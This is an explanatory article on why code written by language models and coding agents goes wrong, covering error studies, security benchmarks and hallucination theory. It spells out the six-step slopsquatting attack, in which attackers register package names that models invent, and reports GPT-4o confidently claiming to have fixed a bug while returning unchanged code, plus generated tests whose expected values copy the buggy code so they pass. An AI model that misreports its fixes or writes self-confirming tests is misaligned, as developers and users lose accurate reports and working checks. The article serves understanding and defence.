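# Unreliable Language Model Output in Software Engineering and the Checking It Requires

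## What do developers ask of language models, and why check the answers?

Software developers use language models to write code, explain it, find faults in it and draft its documentation. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text and code, that produces its answer one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a bracket or a few spaces of indentation. The model uses the developer's request (the prompt) and any text generated so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, often with a little randomness, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. If the text so far ends in `return sum(ratings) /`, the token `len` will get a high probability, because a lot of the code in the training data computes averages this way.

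Many current models produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning comes out of the same loop as the answer. A model can write a whole function without anyone having run any of it. Who runs the code afterwards, and how closely anyone reads it, depends on how the developer uses the model.

### Completion, chat and agents

Automatic code completion is older than language models. Microsoft's IntelliSense, which dates from the late 1990s, completed names and flagged errors as the programmer typed, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, explains that IntelliSense looked up names in the program's own type information and could suggest little beyond them. Tools that learned from code statistically, such as Tabnine from around 2018, completed short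 stretches of a line but could not compose new logic over several lines.

That changed in 2021, when OpenAI further trained its GPT-3 language model on 159 gigabytes of Python code and named the result Codex. On 164 hand-written programming problems, each with a hidden set of tests, a single attempt by Codex succeeded 28.8% of the time. In June of that year GitHub (2021), which hosts much of the world's shared code, launched a preview of Copilot, a tool built on Codex that suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed. The developer still wrote the program and accepted or ignored each suggestion, usually a few lines at a time.

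Chat followed code completion. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers began to describe what they wanted in ordinary language and paste the answer into their files. From 2023, editors such as Cursor put the chat window next to the code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) notes that developers often use chat to generate more code than completion gave them, including full functions.

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a code base (a project's source files) over many steps with little supervision. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) distinguishes agents, which use tools, observe the results and plan their next action, from completion and chat tools, which assist the developer but do not direct the work. For example, an agent that gets an error when it runs a program can edit the code and run it again. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They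 Control* (2025) identifies Devin, a commercial agent from 2024, as the milestone for coding agents. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives approximate dates of 2021–2023 for completion, 2023–2024 for chat and 2025 onward for agents.

Developers still use chatbots now that coding agents are available. Among AI users who answered the latest survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). The most common uses are generating code in areas the developer already knows (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

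Developers have adopted AI tools quickly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using any AI tool rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, when 31% reported using agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that these respondents are volunteers, not a random sample. Stack Overflow also changed the question in 2026, so later results are not directly comparable. The best current figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, though it weighted the answers by region and by familiarity with its products.

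The share of code written this way is harder to determine. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), drawn from the same survey, developers estimated that on average agents wrote about 47% of their code entirely, while about 38% was AI-assisted and about 27% was purely manual. These figures add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, and developers were estimating their own work from memory. Still, the people who submit new code did not type a large part of it.

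### One small change, from request to release

Consider an invented example. An online shop wants to show the average customer rating on each product page, and a developer asks a language model for a Python function that returns the average rating of a product. The model produces this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The developer tries the code on three ratings, 4, 5 and 3, and gets 4.0, so the code appears to work. Then the developer tries a product that went on sale this morning. It has no ratings, so the code divides by a list length of zero and Python stops with an error. A list such as 5, `None`, 4 fails too. `None` marks a missing value in Python, in this case from a customer who left a comment but no stars, and Python cannot add it to a number.

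Crashes like these are the easy case, because nobody can overlook them for long. The developer pastes the errors into the chat and asks for a function that copes with empty lists and missing values. (An agent would probably have run the code and met the errors by itself.) The model now produces:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return 0
    return sum(r or 0 for r in ratings) / len(ratings)
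```

This function no longer crashes on either input. It returns 0 for the new product and 3.0 for the ratings 5, `None`, 4. The second result should be 4.5, the average of the two ratings customers gave, but `r or 0` turns the missing rating into a zero and `len(ratings)` still counts it.

The next step is testing. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output, which is determined by the test oracle. In a test that calls the function on 4, 5 and 3 and checks for 4.0, the oracle is 4.0. Suppose the developer also asks the model to write the tests, and the model works out the expected values by following its own code. For the list with the missing rating, the expected value will be 3.0. The function returns 3.0, so the test passes, and it will fail once somebody corrects the function.

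Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, comes after the tests. One common form is a type checker, which verifies that the program never uses a value of one kind where it needs another. If the developer had declared that the list may contain `None`, a type checker would have flagged the original function, since adding `None` to a number is a type error. It would have missed the empty list, which has the same type as a full one. It reports nothing in the repaired function because every value has a permitted type, and 3.0 and 4.5 are both valid numbers.

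The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that is reviewed before it becomes part of the project. On many projects, this automatically triggers another run of the tests and static analysis. Agents can open pull requests too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of over 456,000 from five leading agents across more than 61,000 projects in six months.

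Next, in code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed change and judges it. In this example, the reviewer is the first participant who might know, from having worked on the shop's database, that a missing rating means a comment without stars. A reviewer who pauses at `r or 0` will ask about it, but one who sees a short function, passing tests and a clean analysis may well approve. The developer then merges the change into the main version of the code, and the shop releases that version to its customers. A good product that a few customers commented on without rating now appears on the site as mediocre, and no error message alerts anyone to the mistake.

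### Why "it runs" is not "it is right"

A program runs if the machine can carry it out without stopping on an error, which anyone can observe. Judging whether the program is right also requires a specification, which is a statement of what the software is supposed to do. A complete specification for the rating function would be short. The function should leave out missing ratings. If no ratings remain, it should return no number, and the page should display "no ratings yet".

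The developer's prompt contained the word "average" and left the model to decide the rest. Nobody had written the rest down, because it seemed too obvious or perhaps because nobody had thought about it until the question came up, as is usual in software projects.

The repaired function is not wrong in itself, either. Suppose a quiz league scores its players by their average over the season and counts a missed round as zero. For the league, 3.0 is correct and 4.5 would be a mistake. The code and inputs are the same as the shop's, but the specification is different. That specification is in the heads of the people who run the shop or the league, so reading the function cannot show which of the two it is meant for.

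The same dependence carries over to tests, because an oracle is a small piece of specification: it records the right answer for one input. Adding more tests does not help if their expected values all come from the code under test. A thousand of them would pass. A useful oracle has to come from somewhere else, such as a calculation by hand, an older system that people already trust, or a general fact about the problem. An average, for instance, can never be lower than the lowest rating in the list. A test that checks only this rule rejects 3.0 for the ratings 5 and 4, and its author does not even need to work out the correct answer. (The rule has gaps of its own. It would let 4.2 through.)

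A coding agent typically edits and reruns until the tests pass, so the oracle also determines when the agent stops. If the oracle is wrong, the agent stops at a wrong answer.

This matters when reading the evidence on how well models program. Each of the 164 problems in the Codex evaluation came with a written description of the task and a hidden set of tests, so somebody had already supplied a specification and an oracle. Developers at work frequently have neither. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, argues from a review of 23 studies that generated code tends to fail differently from human code, being "often syntactically correct but semantically flawed", meaning that it is well formed but does the wrong thing. Developers also meet many other kinds of error, including calls to functions that do not exist. Alenezi concludes that verification, meaning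 any work done to find out whether an output is right, has replaced writing as the step that limits how fast software gets made. This is a judgement from the literature, not a measurement, but it is plausible when a function takes seconds to generate and its specification takes a conversation with a colleague.

Many developers seem to take a similar view. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. But developers can misjudge what is easy to verify. Most programmers would consider a four-line averaging function easy to verify, for example.

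### Who answers for the change

On most projects, the developer who merges a change decides whether it goes in and is responsible for it, however the code was written. The model's maker has never seen the shop's database and doesn't know what a missing rating means in it. The model cannot take a call from an angry customer or face the consequences of a mistake. The developer can find out what the shop wants, can refuse the change, and will probably be the one who has to repair it. The same rule has long applied to code that developers copy from websites.

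Alenezi finds that the literature consistently holds engineers responsible for any faults that remain after checking. Some open-source projects have written their own rules for AI-assisted code. Michels and colleagues report that the Linux kernel community requires contributors to tag AI-assisted changes. The Rust programming language project has banned "vibecoded" contributions.

Vibe coding is the opposite of the process above. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for a way of working in which one would "forget that the code even exists". Michels and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's later distinction that code written entirely by a model is not vibe coding if the developer has reviewed, tested and understood all of it. A vibe coder checks whether the program runs as expected but does not read the code. The most extreme account in their review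 is by the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents at once on a single code base without stopping to read what they wrote.

A vibe coder would have stopped at the repaired function because it ran. That can be sensible for a program whose only user is its author, since a wrong average does that person very little harm, but the shop's customers have not agreed to take that risk.

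## What kinds of errors do developers find in generated code?

The shop's averaging function first crashed and, after a repair, showed customers a wrong number. This one invented example can't show how common each kind of error is or what else goes wrong. To learn that, someone has to collect errors from real projects.

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of the errors developers find in generated code. It searched three places for errors that developers themselves had blamed on an AI tool.

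The first source was the public record of commits on GitHub. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, with a short message describing them. The researchers searched for messages from January 2022 to October 2025 that combined a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase of blame such as "caused by", and the name of one of 17 AI tools. They read all 914 matches. Over half (485) were false alarms, such as messages that credited Copilot with finding a bug. Another 199 were duplicates or no longer accessible, which left 230 commits that repaired an AI tool's mistake.

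The second source was ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared by pasting links into their code or project discussions. The researchers gathered 6,491 of these. They kept conversations that contained code and an apology from ChatGPT, assuming that an apology usually follows a mistake, and dropped the very long ones. That left 299 conversations with 1,863 exchanges, each consisting of one developer message and the reply. In 453 exchanges, someone pointed out or admitted a genuine error in the code from the previous exchange.

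Finally they interviewed 20 people who code with AI tools (17 practitioners and 3 researchers) and marked 185 passages that described a specific problem.

Two researchers labelled each item independently, adding new error types as they needed them, and colleagues settled the disagreements. The commits produced 51 types, the conversations added 25, and the interviews added 11, for a total of 87. New types appeared in about every sixth commit at the start but only once in about 220 interview answers by the end, so the list is probably close to complete for this kind of source.

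The 87 types fall into eight categories:

| Category | Share of errors | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | about 39% | The code runs but does the wrong thing, or fails on unusual input |
| Build, compilation and static errors | about 25% | A call to a function that does not exist |
| Maintainability and readability | about 12% | New code that duplicates what the project already has |
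| Configuration and infrastructure | about 6% | A library version that does not fit the rest |
| Performance | about 4% | Unnecessary computation |
| Testing | about 4% | A test that expects the wrong result |
| User interface | about 4% | A missing or misplaced element on the page |
| Documentation | about 4% | A misleading or outdated description |

### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

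For a developer, it matters a great deal how an error comes to light, and this cuts across the categories in the table.

Most build errors are detected automatically. In languages such as C or Java, a program called a compiler translates the code before it can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language or calls something undefined. Nearly 70 of the errors that Tufano and colleagues collected were calls to functions or attributes that do not exist. These are a form of hallucination, which is generated content that is presented as fact but has no basis. In other cases the model got the grammar of a less common language slightly wrong. One developer had to fix code in CUDA, a language for programming graphics cards, because Gemini had written `__global` instead of `__global__`. Such errors take up developers' time but rarely reach users, because the program cannot be built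 until someone fixes them.

(Python is more forgiving, which is not an advantage here. It usually finds out that a function does not exist only when it reaches the line that calls it. If that line sits in a rarely used branch, the error can wait for months.)

Crashes are also easy to notice, but only once an input triggers them. Tufano and colleagues found 44 cases in which the code did not handle an unusual input, and many resembled the averaging function. One developer ran the generated code, got the error "firstBatch.items is not iterable", and pasted it into the chat. ChatGPT added a check that the list existed. If the first batch of data had contained a list, the program would have run normally until a later batch lacked one.

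In one of the study's cases, an existing security check would have exposed Copilot's error. A developer let Copilot update a project from version 3.5.1 to version 3.5.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The project's script contained the version number and a checksum, a string of characters computed from a file's contents. To guard against doctored files, the script downloads OpenSSL, computes the checksum of the downloaded file and compares it with the stored one. Copilot changed the version number correctly but replaced the checksum with a plausible string that did not match the file. The script would therefore have downloaded the right library and then rejected it.

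A model cannot work out a checksum from the surrounding code, because the checksum depends on a file the model has not seen. A model also cannot work out web addresses, access tokens, prices and many other values this way. The OpenSSL script included a comparison that would expose the checksum Copilot invented, but if Copilot had invented a tax rate, the program would have used it.

Silent errors occur when well-formed code runs but does something other than what the developer wanted. In a project for running polls, the developer discovered that Copilot had added code to sort the poll options alphabetically, "for no reason" according to the commit message. The code sorted correctly and didn't crash, but it would have put the answers in the wrong order in a poll whose options ran from "never" to "always".

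In another project, Copilot called an existing function, `selectRelevantChunks()`, where the developer needed a different one, `selectChunks()`. The developer first suspected that the call passed the wrong type of data, and only later saw that it was the wrong function. The commit message blames Copilot "and my poor review skills", but the error seems easy to miss for a reviewer who doesn't know both functions, because the longer name sounds at least as suitable. Tufano and colleagues counted 36 cases of a real but wrong function or interface, and 32 more in which the code called the right one with the wrong parameters. In one of those 32, code meant to detect the Caps Lock key reacted to the letter T instead, because the model had used that library's key number for T.

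A type checker would normally catch a call to a function that does not exist, but it helps much less here because the types in these calls are often correct. In the interviews, 19 of the 20 participants described subtle bugs in syntactically valid code. This supports Alenezi's conclusion from the literature that generated code tends to be well formed but wrong in its meaning, though the figures above suggest that a quarter of the errors developers complain about still involve ill-formed code.

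Some of the remaining categories are silent in a different sense. The program's output is correct, but the errors make more work for the people who maintain it. Developers reported 26 cases of duplicated or unneeded code. In one, Copilot defined the same class twice in one file, and in another, ChatGPT rewrote a component that the project already had. Performance problems also belong in this group. ChatGPT configured a style sheet generator to scan a whole project when it only needed the HTML files, and nobody notices that kind of waste until the project is large.

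Errors in tests can hide other errors. Most of the testing errors in the commits and conversations were tests that expected the wrong result. Interviewees said that generated tests are often naive or miss what they should cover, although several also said that AI tools make writing tests much less work.

### Why conversations and commits show different errors

In the conversations, Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally unsuitable algorithm, meaning an approach that could not have worked even with every detail right. They found 7 in the commits. They attribute the difference to developers rarely committing code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Developers try the code, see that it fails, and complain to the chatbot or give up on it, so the project's history contains no trace of the failure. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said they had at some point abandoned an AI tool's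 solution completely.

Other errors were more common in the commits, even though the conversations contributed about twice as many items overall. Inadequate error handling appeared 12 times in the commits and once in the conversations. The respective counts were 11 and 4 for incorrect conditions in the program's logic, and 7 and 1 for arithmetic errors. The counts are small, but the pattern makes sense because the errors that reach commits are largely those that a quick trial run misses. A first run exposes a bad algorithm, but it is much less likely to expose a missing check for a failed network connection, because the network was probably working at the time.

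The commits also include 58 build and static errors, which don't fit this account well. These include 17 broken statements and 7 cases of unbalanced parentheses, which almost any attempt to run the code would have exposed. Developers evidently committed this code without running it. One commit message reads "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot".

Interviewees described problems that rarely appeared in the other two sources. Maintainability came up in 95% of the interviews, and five of the 11 error types found only in interviews concern testing, probably because people rarely mention in commit messages that their tests were superficial.

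### What the counts leave out

The shares in the table cover only errors that developers noticed and blamed on AI, so they cannot show how often generated code is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often than human-written code. The alphabetical polls, for example, are in the data only because someone looked at a poll and was annoyed. Silent errors are therefore almost certainly more common than the table suggests, but this method cannot determine by how much. The study also missed errors that developers fixed without recording whether AI or a person had made them.

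The conversations come only from ChatGPT because the researchers' attempts to collect shared conversations from Claude and Gemini were blocked after a few downloads. The commits stop in October 2025 because the archive no longer provides the details after that date. Much of the evidence therefore predates the wide use of coding agents that JetBrains found in mid-2026. Agents run their code and repair the errors, so for developers who work with them today, the share of build errors is probably below a quarter, and the remaining errors are more likely to be silent. This is an inference from how agents work, and the study has no count to confirm it.

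The exact percentages are also uncertain, because deciding what kind of error a commit repairs takes judgement. The two people who labelled each commit chose exactly the same labels only 40% of the time and agreed on at least the broad category 65% of the time. Colleagues then resolved the disagreements, but small differences, such as 4.2% for performance and 3.6% for documentation, still mean very little. The order of the top three categories is much more reliable.

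The filters on the conversations seem to have affected the results less. The researchers checked 30 conversations that were too long for the main study and 30 that contained no apology. The long ones contained 128 further errors, while only two of those without an apology contained any. All of these errors fit types already on the list.

Earlier lists of error types came mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with tests. Wang and colleagues ran six models on the 164 problems from the Codex evaluation and examined 557 wrong solutions. Tufano and colleagues compared their own list of 87 error types with five such taxonomies and found that each covers between 19% and 30% of the list. Fifty of the 87 types appear in none of the five. Part of this gap exists because Tufano and colleagues divided errors into finer categories, and part exists because benchmark problems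 are narrower than real development work. A benchmark problem typically asks for one self-contained function, so a model can't duplicate an existing component, use the wrong library version, make a mistake in the user interface or accidentally delete an earlier feature.

Tufano and colleagues also traced some of the errors to the model and others to vague or incomplete requests. How models come to confidently invent functions and how errors build up over a long conversation need separate treatment. Two kinds of error come first because they can harm people who never saw the code.

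### Invented packages and slopsquatting

Almost all programs are built on packages, which are bundles of code published for others to use. Most Python packages are on a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are on one called npm. A single command, such as `pip install` followed by the package's name, downloads and installs a package. The registries hold millions of packages. Anyone with an email address can add one, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

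When a model writes code, it often names packages that the developer should install, and sometimes it names one that does not exist. Normally this is an error of the loud kind. The install command reports that it can't find the package, and the developer looks for another. The attack called slopsquatting turns this loud error into a silent one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes it in six steps:

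1. The attacker puts many programming questions to one or more models and notes which non-existent packages the answers mention.
2. The attacker registers packages under those names and puts malicious code in them.
3. Later, a developer who has no connection with the attacker asks a model a similar question.
4. The model's answer mentions one of the same names.
5. The developer, or the developer's agent, runs the install command. The name now exists, so the registry delivers the attacker's package and nothing looks wrong.
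6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

The attacker never has to contact the developer or break into anything. Uploading a package is free, and Churilov estimates that querying the models at the scale of his study would cost about $1,160. The name is a play on "typosquatting", an older attack in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it.

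The attack works only if models invent package names often enough and repeat the same ones. Spracklen and colleagues first measured this on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Across 576,000 pieces of generated code, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered about 40,000 questions, half on Python and half on JavaScript, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model. The share of invented package mentions ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript.

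These numbers come from the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, and replace those in the versions Churilov published from May onwards. The earlier versions gave 4.62% to 6.10%, which was too high partly because Churilov had compared the names with a list of packages from 2025, so packages that were new in 2026 counted as invented. The larger cause was that a Python package can have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, developers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`, and the earlier versions counted many correct lines of this sort as hallucinations. For the new version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries, by two methods and on two separate days, and removed the import names he could match to a real package.

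The newer models are only about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, which is a little surprising. The one clear change is that DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model in the group, now performs as well as the others, though one model isn't enough to generalize to all open-weight models. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured error rates too low. However, none of the models could look anything up, and an agent that searches the registry before answering might avoid most of these errors. Stronger models have also replaced most of the five since April.

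The repetition of names matters more to an attacker than the exact rate. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half are one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registers one of these names might catch users of four different companies' models at once. But not all of the names are available to attackers. For example, four of the JavaScript names are in a part of the registry that belongs to one organisation, and PyPI blocks some names outright.

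Churilov could partly answer whether attackers register the package names that models invent, because the list of invented names that all the models shared was accidentally public for six months from the end of April. By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Publishing the list had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that only a rise to about 10% would have been detectable. The registered name from the published list was an empty package. One of the other 24 had contained malware, which npm removed.

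It seems more worrying that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the study began. The models kept recommending these names after the registries had removed the packages. Churilov counted names and registrations but not developers who installed something harmful, so slopsquatting has been shown to be possible but so far has very few documented uses.

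Checking that a package exists before installing it protects developers only until an attacker publishes a package under that name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied small models that developers can run on their own computers. Their detector flagged 179 package names in the models' answers as suspicious, and half of those names were already on PyPI. They conclude that an existence check would have missed half of the danger. This is right in principle, but the number is doubtful. The detector took names from import lines, and 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages were for `pil`, the name Python code uses to import the image package Pillow. In many of these cases the model's code was probably correct, and the only risk was that somebody would try to install the package under its import name. Churilov had to remove the same confusion between import names and package names from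 his own figures.

### Working code with a hole in it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owners don't want, such as reveal other customers' data. Vulnerabilities are usually silent errors, because the program responds correctly to ordinary use and the flaw shows only when someone sends input that no honest user would send.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked the agent Kimi K3 to rebuild a missing part of a Java program that imports archives of files. The specification required the program to read each file in the archive as YAML, a common text format for settings. The agent wrote 207 lines of code that used the default loader from a YAML library. It compiled the program, wrote a test with 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and extended the test to 33 checks. The result passed all 14 of the researchers'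 functional tests but failed all four of their security tests, because the default loader creates whatever kind of program object the file specifies. Anyone who could upload an archive could use this to attack the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader for the same task.

Wu and colleagues built 450 coding tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, the agent had to write a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The task descriptions said what the code should do but did not mention security. The security tests carried out a real attack on the running program. Across six agents, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at only 25.1%, and the other five agents ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

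The agents' results varied widely by type of vulnerability. They did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which careful programmers already prevent with a check at that point in the code. About a third of those solutions both worked and were secure, compared with 0.7% for flaws in which a program reveals information it should keep private. Those flaws are harder to avoid because, as with the shop's missing ratings, the description leaves out something the agent needs. For example, whether a page may show a customer's address depends on a rule that the description did not state and that an agent cannot infer from knowing Java.

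Wu and colleagues chose each task because somebody had already made a security mistake at that point in a real program. The tasks are therefore hard cases, and the results don't show that three quarters of all generated code is insecure. No human programmers attempted the tasks for comparison. The agents also had no hint that security mattered. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three agents they retested improved by 16 or 17 percentage points.

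The same caution applies to older and better-known numbers. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot programming tasks designed around high-risk weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. That figure predates current models, and Kadam (2026) cites it as background in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies. Many articles repeat another figure, 45%. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), for example, gives it as the share of AI code samples that failed security tests. It comes from Veracode, a company that sells software security testing. Veracode may well have counted correctly, but it has an interest in the result, and a failure rate on its chosen tests is again no estimate for everyday code. Kadam's review treats industry data as "grey literature" and does not use it as evidence for or against any technique, which seems the right policy here too.

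*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compares the security of generated and human-written code by measuring both in the same way. It covers 182 open-source projects to which both people and agents regularly contributed, from May 2025 to May 2026. Xia and Miller identified agents' commits by the signatures that the tools leave and treated the remaining commits as human. For every commit, they ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the changed files as they stood before and after, so they could attribute any new warning to that commit rather than to existing code.

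The agents' commits introduced more security weaknesses than the human commits, and more dependencies with known vulnerabilities. Outside security, agent and human code needed about the same amount of later change overall, but agent code needed corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate.

The strength of this comparison is that the human code comes from the same projects and months as the AI code. But Semgrep matches patterns in a program's text, so its warnings need checking and may turn out to be harmless. Some of the "human" commits from 2025 and 2026 also surely contain unattributed AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

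Other studies have found fewer warnings in AI code than in human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified AI code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each piece with human code of similar length from the same project. To reduce the chance of counting unlabelled AI code as human, it took the human samples from before each project's first visible use of AI. CodeQL, a different analysis tool, gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines for the AI code and 13.56 for the human code. Roughly half of the warnings concerned unused or ineffective code, which is untidy but not usually a security risk. The rates of high-risk warnings were practically equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

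*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by humans. The search used simple text patterns and covered only eight classes of weakness, and Kraishan calls the results "smells". Rates also varied among agents. Claude Code's was 9.5%, but its pull requests were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for humans, which gave the search more text to match.

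*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 787,562 human functions, each with AI versions written from the same description. The AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, the human versions had more high-severity warnings. But the AI code for Python and Java came partly from GPT-3.5, which is far behind the models developers use now, and the human functions were about twice as long.

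All four results rest on static analysis, which can detect a dangerous function call but not a page's failure to hide a customer's address. Agents in Wu and colleagues' tests did worst on flaws like the second, so agent and human code could produce warnings at the same rate without being equally secure. Xia and Miller have the most recent data of the four, drawn from agents working in real projects, which is how most professional developers now use the technology. Their result suggests that agents' code is currently less secure than human code, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Even a slightly higher rate of flaws would matter, because agents write more and more of the code.

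The security of agents' code also depends on the code around it, because agents imitate what they find in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or less secure, for example because it lacked a check on the length of some data. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was less secure, and all five agents tested showed the effect, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a second experiment, agents built new web applications alongside existing, unrelated ones. The effect was much smaller there, with 3.4% fewer correct and secure solutions when the existing applications were insecure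 than when there were none.

Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why the code looked as it did, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. An old, unfixed flaw written by a human developer can therefore serve as the pattern for new ones.

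## Why do models give wrong answers without warning?

*A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) describes language models as predicting plausible continuations instead of retrieving verified facts. An agent does this both when it writes flawless code and when it copies code that lacks a length check from a neighbouring file. The plausible continuation is usually right, but when it is wrong, the text looks the same, because no step in the calculation checks whether the answer is correct.

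### Names that ought to exist

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 small tasks from the history of eight open-source C projects. One task was to write a function that returns the number of elements in an object, which stores them in a hash table. The human programmer had read the count from a field called `size`. GPT-4o and Ministral3 instead called a function, `hashtable_size()`, and Qwen3-Coder read a field called `entries`. Neither name appeared in the file the models had received, and the code did not compile.

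Both are good names, though. C programmers often name a function after the structure it works on, and a person who had to guess would probably choose something similar. The model produces `hashtable_size` the same way it produced `len` in the averaging function. But the training data contains `len` in countless files and little or nothing about the fields of a small C library, so the model follows general naming conventions instead. The model computes a probability for every token, but most tools don't show it. It would be hard to interpret anyway, since a low probability can mean either that the model lacks a fact or that several names for a new variable were equally good.

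Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a lower limit on how often such errors occur. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It starts from a different task: sorting a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible but false. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One simply counts a statement as valid if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate badly:

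error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

A stranger's birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the fraction in the formula is tiny. If the date never occurs in the training text, sorting true dates from false ones goes wrong half the time. The formula doubles that rate, so a model that names a date will almost always be wrong. For a whole class of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts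 seen once indicates how many were never seen at all, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

Code contains both learnable patterns and arbitrary facts. Brackets and loops follow rules that recur in every file, so models rarely get them wrong in common languages. The name of a field in a small library or the exact name of a registered package is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, and can't be inferred from those patterns, which is why models invent packages.

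### Old versions and missing facts

A model's training data ends at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterward. The Python library pandas, which handles tables of data, removed its `append` method for tables in version 2.0, released in 2023. A model whose training data ended before then cannot have learned of the change. A model with later data has still learned from many years of code that calls `append`, so it may call the old method unless its context shows which version the project uses.

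Chong and colleagues observed this problem when GPT-4o was fixing bugs. The model sometimes listed public code that its answer drew on, and 5 of the 16 sources it listed contained the faulty code from before the fix. In one of these cases, GPT-4o was asked to prevent a crash in a hash table. It returned the code unchanged and confidently stated that it had fixed the bug.

Chong and colleagues also compared tasks from before and after May 2024, when they say GPT-4o's training data ended. On the video software FFmpeg, GPT-4o solved 7 of 45 earlier tasks and 3 of 30 later ones. They call this concerning, but three successes are too few to establish a decline.

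Other facts are missing because they were never public. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the abbreviation came from.

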